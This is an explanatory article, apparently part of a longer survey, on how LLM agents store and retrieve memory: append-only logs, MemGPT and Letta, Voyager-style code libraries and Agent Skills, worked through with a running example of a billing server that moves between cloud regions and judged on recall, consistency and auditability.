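# Memory in LLM agents: logs, code libraries, task-specific stores and unified knowledge bases

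## How agents use memory, and three ways to judge it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop. The model receives an input, chooses an action (often a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a database), receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. An agent's memory is the set of records the program keeps outside the model so that later steps or sessions can use information from earlier ones. These records may be a transcript of everything that happened, a database of facts with sources and dates, or a folder of working code.

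One proposal is for an agent to keep a single knowledge base for all its tasks, with explicit rules for what it may add, which entries override others, and what it must remove. The alternatives are simpler. To compare them, we need to understand the mechanisms they share and what a good memory should do.

### Why the model is not enough

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, hold a great deal of general knowledge. But they do not change on their own between sessions, so they don't retain what an agent learns as it works. Developers can change them through further training or by editing the weights behind a particular fact, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this costly and warns that it can overwrite or distort what the model already knew. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory as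 an external repository that connects frozen weights to a changing environment.

The other place for information is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and the model's own reply all count toward it. *Context windows*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a limit of up to one million tokens (word fragments), depending on the model. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500. Pasting everything in is sensible for a modest amount of material, but accuracy falls as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. The window's contents also don't carry over between sessions. VentureBeat quotes the company's engineers as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

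When a single conversation outgrows the context window, the program can summarize the older part and continue. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes how repeated summaries can lose rare details. For example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. Du proposes keeping the raw records in a store outside the window.

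### A server that moves

Suppose an agent looks after a company's computer systems. In March it queries the server inventory and learns that the billing server is in region A, one of a cloud provider's locations. The web shop is in region A too, so the agent estimates that a billing request should take about 5 milliseconds. It also writes a deployment script that contains region A's address. The script is a short program that installs new versions of the billing software. In April engineers move the server to region B, and the agent comes across the notice in one of its sessions.

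The March entry about the location is now stale, meaning it was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. The estimate and the script are dependent entries because the agent derived them from the location. Neither appears in the April notice, but both may now be wrong.

An agent that starts a session in May with none of these records must look everything up again. If it has only the March records, it may do worse, because it can confidently deploy to the wrong place. According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a note that remains after the reason for it is gone "misdirects work instead of guiding it".

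### Write, manage, read

Du puts the agent's loop into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The top line gives the action $a_t$ at step $t$. The model $\pi$ chooses it based on the current input $x_t$ (such as a user's message), the goals $g_t$, and whatever the reading function $R$ fetches from the memory store $M_t$. The bottom line gives the store for the next step. The update function $U$ combines the old store with the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any signal of success $r_t$. $U$ includes both writing and managing, which are worth considering separately.

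The write step turns the raw material of a session (messages, tool results, the model's own reasoning and error reports) into candidate entries. The agent may keep the material word for word, or a model may extract the parts that look useful. For example, a model might reduce two hundred lines of inventory output to one entry: "billing server, region A, from the server inventory, 12 March". The rest is lost unless another record has it. Selection therefore risks discarding something the agent will need later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) observes that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

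The manage step takes the candidates and the existing store and returns a revised store. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into resolving conflicts, limiting the store's size, and consolidation, which means rewriting several memories into fewer, more general ones. April's notice should be checked against March's entry at this step. Some stores have no such step and simply grow. Others do the work in the background. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates the memories. Developers can let it change memories automatically or review the changes first.

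In the read step, the agent turns the current input and the task into a query and puts a few of the stored entries into the context window as text. The user's own words may make a poor query. Du points out that somebody who types "Why did that crash?" wants the crash report from two sessions ago, but the stored sentence most similar to the question is probably something else. One remedy is to have the model rewrite the question before the search. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes some systems that read once, at the start of a task, and others that read throughout it.

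What an agent reads from memory affects its actions, which affect what it writes next. One bad write can therefore corrupt the store for many steps, so the manage step matters.

### Searching by word and by meaning

Keyword search looks for entries that share words with the query. BM25, a standard formula for it, gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less to the score each time a word repeats, and adjusts for the length of the entry.

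Embedding search compares texts by meaning. A separate model turns each entry into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The query gets a vector too, and the search returns the entries whose vectors are closest to it in direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' magnitudes. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

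Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query "Where does invoicing run?" has the vector (3, 4), and the March entry, "The billing server is in region A", has (4, 3). Each has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. An entry about the office holiday calendar, at (4, −3), scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Keyword search would have missed the billing entry, which shares no words with the query.

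Keyword search works better than embedding search for exact names. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example query "Error code TS-999". An embedding search might return passages about error codes in general, while a keyword search finds that exact string. A system can run both searches and merge their rankings.

Neither method accounts for time by itself. April's entry, "The billing server is in region B", differs from March's by one letter, so we can give it a nearby vector, (4.1, 2.9). Its similarity to the query is 0.95, slightly below the stale March entry's 0.96. A search that returned only the top result would send the agent to region A. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge can be wrong and still look highly relevant.

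### Events, facts and skills

Researchers describe the contents of a store with terms borrowed from psychology. Episodic memory records what happened, such as the agent's inventory query on 12 March and the answer it got. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the server's location, without recording when or how the agent learned them. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something, such as a deployment script.

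Entries can change from one kind to another. In an example from Du, a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the three episodes become one fact, that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. Most current systems need an explicit prompt or a fixed trigger to make this change, and Du calls the available methods fragile and hard to validate.

Much of this resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. Both use the same search tools. Zhou and colleagues describe RAG as typically stateless and read-only, meaning that it fetches passages from a fixed collection to help with one answer and leaves the collection unchanged. An agent also writes to its memory as it works, so the memory can fill up with the agent's own mistakes. Hu and colleagues concede that the boundary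 has become less clear as retrieval systems have become more dynamic. Researchers in both fields treat HippoRAG as work on long-term memory.

Anthropic defines memory narrowly, as what Claude learns from experience and keeps across sessions, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's post. This definition excludes changes to the weights, anything the model picks up within one conversation, and the summaries that let a conversation run past the context window.

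### Four designs

A log stores events in the order they happened. The agent keeps each entry as written and normally only adds new ones. For the billing server, a log would contain the inventory query from March and the notice from April, perhaps many thousands of lines apart.

A code library holds executable procedures, or skills, that an agent can find and run again. Du's clearest example is Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, which saved each working routine as JavaScript with a plain-language description so that it could find the routine later. The deployment script would go in a code library.

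A task-specific store has a format and scope limited to one task, website, application or project. For example, a file of notes on the billing system may be excellent for work on billing, but an agent working on the web shop may never open it.

A unified knowledge base is a single store of explicit statements, organized by subject, that an agent reads from and writes to in all its tasks. The billing server would have one page or node there, with its location and possibly links to the estimate and the script. Such a store is rule-governed if it has stated rules for what the agent may add, what overrides what, and what the agent must withdraw. A unified store isn't necessarily rule-governed, since an agent could keep everything in one wiki with no rules.

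Working systems tend to mix types of memory, and Du calls hybrid stores the norm in production. Anthropic's account of memory has four layers, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026): raw transcripts, selected notes, a wiki arranged by topic, and a little information that the model gets at the start of each session. The transcripts are a log, and the wiki is close to a knowledge base. In practice, the choice is often which layer the agent should trust when two disagree.

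### Recall, consistency and auditability

Recall is the share of the information needed for a task that reaches the model's context window, counting only information the agent has encountered before. The agent may fail to record a fact, delete it later, or miss it when searching. Search engineers use the word more narrowly, for the share of relevant documents that appear in, say, the top 20 results.

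Consistency is how far the entries in force agree with one another and with the latest evidence. An entry is in force if the agent would treat it as true today, so an old location labeled "superseded" does not make the store less consistent. The definition includes evidence because entries can all agree with one another and still be out of date. In May, this is true of a store that holds only the March records (region A, 5 milliseconds, a script for region A).

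Auditability is how far a person can see what the store holds, where it came from and what it influenced, and can correct or delete it. This depends on provenance, the record of which source or event an entry came from and when. The record also has to show what relies on each entry, so that an engineer who corrects the server's location can find the script that depends on it.

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) make similar demands in *HEAMS*, a test suite for agent memory from Mozilla and the Quebec institute Mila. They want a memory system to recall what is useful, revise what new evidence contradicts, faithfully report its entries and where they came from, and correct or delete entries on request. They also want the stored memories to be coherent and consistent with one another, but their suite doesn't test for that yet.

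A store can do well on one criterion and badly on another. If it holds "region A" and "region B", both undated, and every search returns both, recall is excellent but consistency is poor. If the single line "region B", with no source, replaces the pair, the agent will do the right thing in May, but nobody can check where the line came from. A complete log can show where everything came from, but the April notice is one line among a hundred thousand, and the search may well miss it. An empty store contains no contradictions, and Goel and colleagues make much the same point about a system that stores nothing. In their experiments, systems that scored well on performance sometimes scored poorly on privacy, security and users' control over their own records.

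## Logs of raw experience

The simplest of the four designs is a timestamped log that the agent searches later. The write step only appends entries and the manage step does nothing, so the agent has to decide what matters during the read step.

### The memory stream

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small town with 25 characters, each run by a ChatGPT model. Every character had a memory stream, a list of entries in plain English such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each entry included the times it was created and last retrieved.

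The memory streams outgrew the model's context window, and summarizing them produced bland answers. Asked what she was passionate about, Isabella, who works at the café, talked about event collaborations and cleanliness when the model was given a summary. When it was given a few well-chosen memories instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

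To choose those memories, the program gives every entry a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six game days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program creates the entry. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the query. The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with every weight $\alpha$ set to 1. It includes as many of the top-scoring entries as fit in the prompt.

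Suppose the agent that looks after the billing server uses this formula, with real hours in place of game hours. On 12 May it searches for "Where does invoicing run?". It retrieved the March entry the day before, for a routine deployment, and last retrieved the holiday calendar ten days earlier. It stored the April notice 28 days earlier and hasn't retrieved it since. The similarities are the ones worked out earlier, and the importance ratings are plausible guesses.

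| Entry | Recency, raw → scaled | Importance, raw → scaled | Relevance, raw → scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: region A | 0.887 → 1.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.960 → 1.00 | 2.50 |
| April: region B | 0.034 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.952 → 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Holiday calendar | 0.300 → 0.31 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.000 → 0.00 | 0.31 |

The stale March entry scores highest by a clear margin, even though the model rated the April correction as more important. Scaling over only three entries exaggerates the gaps, but the order would probably stay the same in a stream of thousands, because March would lead by about 0.85 on recency and April by only about 0.33 on importance.

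The formula measures recency from the last retrieval, so each time the agent uses the March entry, that entry becomes more likely to come up again. If the formula measured from creation instead, the April entry would rank higher. Measuring from retrieval is reasonable for simulated townspeople, since it keeps a character's recent thoughts easy to retrieve. Importance can also go out of date because the model sets it only once, so the March entry keeps its 5 after the server has moved. If both entries fit into the prompt, the model may notice the dates and pick region B, but the score doesn't make that more likely.

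### Reflections

A character whose memory held only observations drew poor conclusions. When Klaus, a student, had to name one person he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he often passed but hardly knew, because Wolfgang appeared in the most memory entries.

Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, which are general statements that the model derives from the stream. The program starts a round of reflection when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the 100 latest entries and asks for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieves entries relevant to each question and asks the model for insights, along with the numbers of the entries that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because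 of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program adds each insight to the stream with pointers to the cited entries. The insight can then be retrieved like any other entry and used in later reflections. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The pointers are useful for auditing. If the billing agent had written its 5-millisecond estimate as a reflection, an engineer could follow the pointer back to the March location. But when the location changes, the design has no step for finding the reflections that depend on it, so the estimate would stay in the stream with its old rating.

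To test the parts of the design, the researchers interviewed the characters after two days of game time and asked 100 people to rank five sets of answers by how believable they were. They converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system from multiplayer games in which a higher number means more wins. The full design scored 29.89. Without reflections it scored 26.88, and without reflections or plans 25.64. Crowdworkers who played the characters scored 22.95, and the model with no access to the stream scored 21.21. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two. The weaker versions answered from memories that the full design had built up, so the true differences may be larger. The rankings do not measure whether the answers were true.

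The agents in *Generative Agents* made errors both in retrieving memories and in using them. Isabella correctly remembered that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. Tom knew what he wanted to talk about at the Valentine's party but wasn't sure that there was a party, because the search had returned one memory and missed another. A more capable model might have avoided the first two errors, but preventing Tom's required a better search.

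### MemGPT and Letta

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) uses an idea from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between memory and disk. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to memory and external databases to disk.

The window has three parts. Fixed instructions explain the system to the model. A small block called the working context holds key facts, and the model edits it through function calls. The rest is a queue of recent messages and tool results, which begins with a summary of older messages no longer in the queue. Outside the window, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage keeps any other text the model decides to save.

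With a window of 8,000 tokens and the paper's example settings, the program inserts a warning at 5,600 tokens (70%) so that the model can select information to save. At 8,000, the program removes about 4,000 tokens of messages from the queue, and the model writes a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. Those messages remain in recall storage indefinitely. The model can search for them later, and the program puts the results at the back of the queue. If the April notice leaves the window this way, the summary may omit it, but it will still be in recall storage.

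Packer and colleagues compared summaries with searchable logs by asking questions about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when given a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when it could search the full messages through MemGPT. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% and 93.4%. The sessions had roughly a dozen messages each, so all five would have fit in GPT-4 Turbo's context window. The experiment is therefore good evidence that summaries lose details, but weaker evidence that search works in a very large log.

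Letta, the successor to MemGPT, at first kept much the same tiers. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes editable memory blocks that are always in the context window, recall memory for the raw history of older messages, and archival memory for saved facts that have already been processed. Recall and archival memory each have a search tool.

Letta has since rebuilt the processed part of its agents' memory. According to Letta's *MemFS*, all its agents now keep their memory as text files in git, which records every version of a file. Top-level files go into the prompt on every turn, and the agent opens others when it needs them. The message log remains, and agents search past conversations separately. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes background agents that review recent conversations and write lessons into the files, so the agent no longer has to depend on the log for what it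 knows.

### What a log preserves

Suppose the April notice read: "Billing moves to region B on 20 April. The old address will work until 30 April." A summary might reduce this to "billing is in region B". That is enough for a deployment in May, but it doesn't explain why a deployment to region A succeeded on 25 April. The explanation depends on the exact wording of the notice and the order of events, both of which a log preserves.

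Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents that records each session as an append-only log of everything that happened. The service stores the log outside both the context window and the program that calls the model, so if that program crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also read part of the log by position, such as the few events before a particular action. The design avoids irreversible choices about what to keep, which Anthropic warns can cause failures. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that developers can reconstruct a whole run from its session.

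*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) similarly argues, based on experiments on rewritten lessons, that raw episodes should be treated as evidence in their own right.

### Where logs break down

An agent that prints 200 lines of server inventory every morning adds 73,000 lines to its log in a year, most of them identical. Coding agents' logs also contain repeated text. *TraceLite* (2026) examined runs in which GPT-5.6-Luna fixed real software issues and found that 41.75% of observations overlapped with at least one other in the same run. In one case, two different tool operations returned the same list of code changes. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) describes other waste, such as file listings full of cache files and an editing tool whose replies repeat text from the request.

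Disk space is cheap, so a large log causes more trouble for search than for storage. If the agent ran the inventory query on thirty mornings before the move, the log holds thirty entries for region A and one notice for region B. A search that returns ten entries could return only entries for region A and miss the notice.

The log also doesn't mark which value of a fact is current. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) notes that in an append-only store, updated facts compete with stale content "on equal terms". Deleting the oldest entries when space runs out is a poor remedy because it can remove a standing instruction from January that still applies and keep an error from last week.

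Timestamps help identify stale entries when two entries plainly concern the same thing, but often the connection is less clear. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's advice about commuting. Even a direct correction can be hard to match with the entry it corrects. In one test in *StaleBench* (2026), a model could edit only the five stored entries nearest to each new one. When the new entry used a short form of a name, the search missed the older entry with the full name, and the stale value remained.

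An agent that resolves conflicts between log entries only when it reads them has to resolve the same conflict every time it comes up. *Memory of Memory* (Qin, 2026) compared this approach with a store that resolves conflicts when new information arrives and keeps the displaced values as history. On chains of successive revisions, the store's score stayed at 100%, while the score for resolving conflicts at query time fell to 25%. A stale store may be worse than none, and *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests this possibility by including an agent that writes nothing.

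### Evidence and working memory

These failures occur when a log serves as working memory, meaning that the agent searches it and acts on whatever comes back, as the characters in *Generative Agents* did with their memory streams. A log can instead serve as evidence. The agent then acts on a smaller, current record, and people or programs use the log to check, repair or rebuild that record. A heading in Anthropic's account of its service expresses this second view: "The session is not Claude's context window".

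A log used as evidence would still hold both locations of the billing server. The current record would read "region B, from the notice of 14 April", and the agent would use that record to deploy. An engineer who doubted the record could look up the notice.

Several systems now work roughly like this. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) records the work of coding agents from different companies in one append-only file. A program uses that file to generate others on current state, decisions and tasks, which nobody edits by hand. ChatGPT has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the notes ChatGPT saved during conversations, a feature introduced in 2024, tended to go stale. A background process now uses the chat history to keep its memories current, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

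An agent can retrieve outdated information from its logs even when it stores current facts separately. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the documentation for an agent that stores its memory in text files, recommends replacing a changed preference in the user's profile and leaving the dated history in daily notes. But the agent's memory search also covers the daily notes, so an old preference can still appear in search results.

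*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) goes furthest in using the log as evidence. Its system, ActiveGraph, records the cause of every event and computes the agent's current state, a graph, by replaying the log from the start. The log includes the model's replies, so a replay makes no new model calls and always produces the same graph. A demonstration that researched three sample companies produced 671 events, and a reader can trace each claim in the final memos to the model call that produced it. Developers can also branch a run at any event, change a setting and compare the results.

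Nakajima does not claim that any of this makes an agent better at its tasks. A replay also reproduces the model's mistakes. If the model misread the April notice and recorded region C, every replay would put the billing server in region C until a new event corrected it.

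## Code libraries

If an agent saves the program it used to deploy the billing software in March to a code library, it can repeat the job with one call or use the program as part of a larger one. With only a log, even if it records exactly how the job was done, the agent has to find those entries and work out which steps mattered.

### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, designed their Minecraft agent to build its own code library. Players of the game gather materials and craft tools, starting with wood and moving up through stone and iron to diamond. The agent repeats this cycle:

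1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt contains the agent's inventory, surroundings and past successes and failures, along with the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt lists the game's basic commands and up to five relevant skills from the library, and asks for functions that later programs can reuse.
3. The program runs in the game. The game returns messages, such as how many more iron ingots the agent needs, and any errors in the code.
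4. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the agent has completed the task. If it hasn't, GPT-4 gets a critique and rewrites the code. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the check succeeds, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the library stores the program under the embedding of that description.
6. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan, and the agent searches the library for skills with similar descriptions. These go into the prompt at step 2, so the new program can call the old ones.

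To find out what the library contributed, the researchers ran the agent without it. The table gives the average number of rounds of prompting over three runs. For the last four tasks, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory, but the full version kept its library.

| Task | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
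| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3 runs succeeded) | none succeeded |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (2 of 3 runs succeeded) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

The library made little difference to the early tools, but the agent without it tended to stop making progress later on, as we'd expect if the benefit comes from building new skills out of old ones. Three runs are too few to say much about the diamond tool, but the results in the new world all favor the library. It also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 of its runs there without the library and succeeded in four with it.

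The success check mattered more than any other kind of feedback. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. But the check sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognize that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

### Checking skills by running them

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which builds a code library for web tasks. The agent first attempts a task by clicking and typing. If a model judges the attempt successful, ASI turns the reusable parts into Python functions, such as one that searches for a product.

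ASI then tests the new functions. It rewrites the original attempt so that it calls them, and deletes any basic actions after the last call. Without this deletion, the agent could repeat the answer it found the first time, and the test would pass even if the functions did nothing. ASI runs the rewritten steps on the website and lets the agent finish the task. It saves a function only if a model judges the task solved, the run called at least one new function, and every such call changed the page. Functions passed in 15.6% of turns, while a comparable system that saved written workflows without testing them added something in 31.4%.

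On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.7% with no skills, 36.3% with the written workflows and 40.4% with ASI. In a separate experiment on the shopping site, the agent solved 32.6% of tasks with untested workflows, 39.0% with ASI's tested functions rewritten as text, and 40.1% when it could call those functions as code. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from testing the skills rather than from making them callable. The untested workflows also contained more redundant steps, which may account for part of the gain.

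Code is much easier to test than prose. After every edit to a deployment script, an engineer can run it on a copy of the billing server and see whether the new release starts, but can't run a note that says to deploy carefully. If the script is in git, the engineer can see which lines changed between versions and restore an old version with one command. Git can do the same for notes, but without a test it's harder to know which version to keep. Restoring an old script doesn't undo what the new one did to the server.

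### Agent Skills

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a looser format called a skill, which is a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can find and load when it needs them. For example, a company branding skill in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* has a main instruction file, separate guides for documents and slide decks, and a Python script that applies a template. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the rest if the skill looks relevant.

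Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025) noted that the standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code as adopters, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex joined them within two days. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, although the total may include copies of the same skill from different sources.

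Only the instruction file is required, so some skills contain no code and are simply written workflows. People write many of the skills, whereas Voyager and ASI generated all of their own.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks in fields from cybersecurity to finance, nearly all of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each of 18 combinations of a model and an agent program attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, and automatic tests graded each attempt as a pass or a fail. People had written the skills independently of the benchmark, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer.

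The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7). The skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

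These averages probably overstate how much a typical skill helps. The team discarded candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each agent received only skills that people had chosen for its task.

The researchers also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves, using three of the combinations:

| Agent and model | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
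|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

An agent read the task and wrote the skills in one session, then attempted the task with them in a fresh session. The agent-written skills made all three combinations perform worse, partly because the agents often ignored them. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills in the second session. In at least one Claude Code run, writing the skill left no room to finish the task.

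Agents also trusted bad skills. According to one skill, the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimeters, and its script converted them accordingly. In both runs that the researchers examined, the agents used the script without checking the units and got a mass about a thousand times off from the expected answer. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading too, so the assumption may have been defensible.

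This experiment isn't a good test of learning from experience because the agent was instructed not to solve the task in the first session. Voyager and ASI save a skill only after it has worked at least once.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) retested ASI with newer models on four of the WebArena sites, against a plain agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps instead of 10. The extra steps usually used fewer tokens than ASI's skills, since ASI uses tokens to write and test functions and then to include them in the prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent solved 44.8% of tasks using 74,000 tokens per task, while ASI solved 41.0% using 107,000. The plain agent also did better with the two other models. Even when limited to 10 steps, it beat ASI on three of the four sites with Gemini.

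ASI's earlier advantage may therefore have depended on a weaker model. But the WebArena tasks are mostly self-contained, so an agent has little need for memory. Hajimiri and colleagues also note that the work of building a library in advance can be spread over many later tasks. The billing agent's deployment script would be an example if the agent used it every week for a year.

### Finding a skill in a large library

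A deployed agent has to choose from whatever skills someone has installed, but *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests with hand-picked ones.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested the effect of library size by adding irrelevant skills to 82 SkillsBench tasks while keeping the relevant ones available. Agents running three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the skills they needed when no irrelevant skills were added, but only 27.4% when 1,000 were added. The share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%, while they rarely opened the wrong one.

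The models could still recognize most of the skills they needed, selecting 73.9% of them when they only had to choose from the same enlarged library and not do the task. In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant names and descriptions with placeholders of about the same length. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the main problem was the content of the irrelevant text rather than its length.

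Task success fell less than recall. The chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts dropped from 51.6% to 38.6%, still above the roughly 29% that the models reached without skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents changes to the SkillsBench tasks between versions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the original SkillsBench results. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate barely changed, from 64.9% to 62.2%, while its recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. A strong model can work around a missing skill, so we can't judge a library's recall from the agent's success rate.

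One remedy is to choose up to five skills before starting the task and show the agent only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this raised the success rate of one model, GLM-5, from 42.7% to 58.5%. It also cut average token use across the three models by almost three quarters. However, this selection may leave out a skill the agent later needs.

In other tests, the decline came at different library sizes. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the decline had occurred by ten skills, with little change between ten and thirty. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), older GPT-4o models chose the correct skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the threshold depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how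 distinct the skills are.

The wording of a description also affects retrieval. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested methods of searching 78 records of simulated household chores for procedures that fit a new task. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results come first. The method that did best on tasks with familiar objects scored 0.844 on those tasks, but 0.592 on tasks with new objects. Searching summaries that left out the objects, such as "heat item", scored 0.754 with familiar objects and 0.671 with new ones. The records were lists of actions, not code, and the GPT-5 model that judged relevance often disagreed with human annotators. Still, the result suggests that an agent working on the web shop would more easily find a script described as "install a new version of a service" than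 one described only in terms of billing.

### Where tests and scripts fail

The agent's deployment script passed its test in March. If the agent repeats the test on 25 April, after the move, the script will still pass because the old address hasn't been switched off yet. A test covers only the conditions at the time, and this second pass would make the agent more confident in a script that is about to fail. In May the script will probably stop with an error, which is easier to notice than a stale note. But if someone has given the old address to another machine, the script could install the billing software there.

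Scripts for websites can break even faster. ASI's functions often refer to buttons and text boxes by ID numbers that the browser software reassigns as the page changes. Hajimiri and colleagues explain that after a function's first click, the next ID it uses may belong to a different button or to nothing. The function may then stop with an error, do nothing, or click the wrong thing. An agent that looks at the page before every action can adapt.

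In *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), agents learned skills on one version of a website and then did the same tasks on another. ASI's success rate fell from 53.7% to 41.8%, and to 15.8% when pop-ups also blocked the page. Agents with written workflows held up only slightly better, falling from 50.1% to 41.3% and 16.9%. Broken code can't explain most of ASI's decline, because its agents called a saved function less than once in every five tasks. But the failure rate of those calls did rise, from 9.8% to 13.5% on the new version and 36.0% with pop-ups.

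Similar problems occur on live websites. *EconSkills* (2026) tested skills on sites that publish economic data. A matched skill improved results in 27 of 100 comparisons and worsened them in 12. Page redesigns sometimes blocked the route recorded in a skill. *WebXSkill* (2026) attaches written guidance to each step of a program so that the agent can adapt when a page differs from the one the code was written for.

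Facts inside code are also hard to find. The billing script's description might be "deploys the billing software", and the code might identify the server only by a numerical address. A search for "region A" would then miss the script, even though the script works only if the server is in region A.

When the April notice arrives, the agent may correct its own record of the server's location. The library doesn't link that record to the script, so the script keeps the old address unless the agent separately tracks which entries depend on which. An engineer could avoid this problem by having the script look up the address in the server inventory each time it runs. The library would then store only the procedure, and the location would need to be correct in only one place.

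## Task-specific stores of lessons, workflows and project notes

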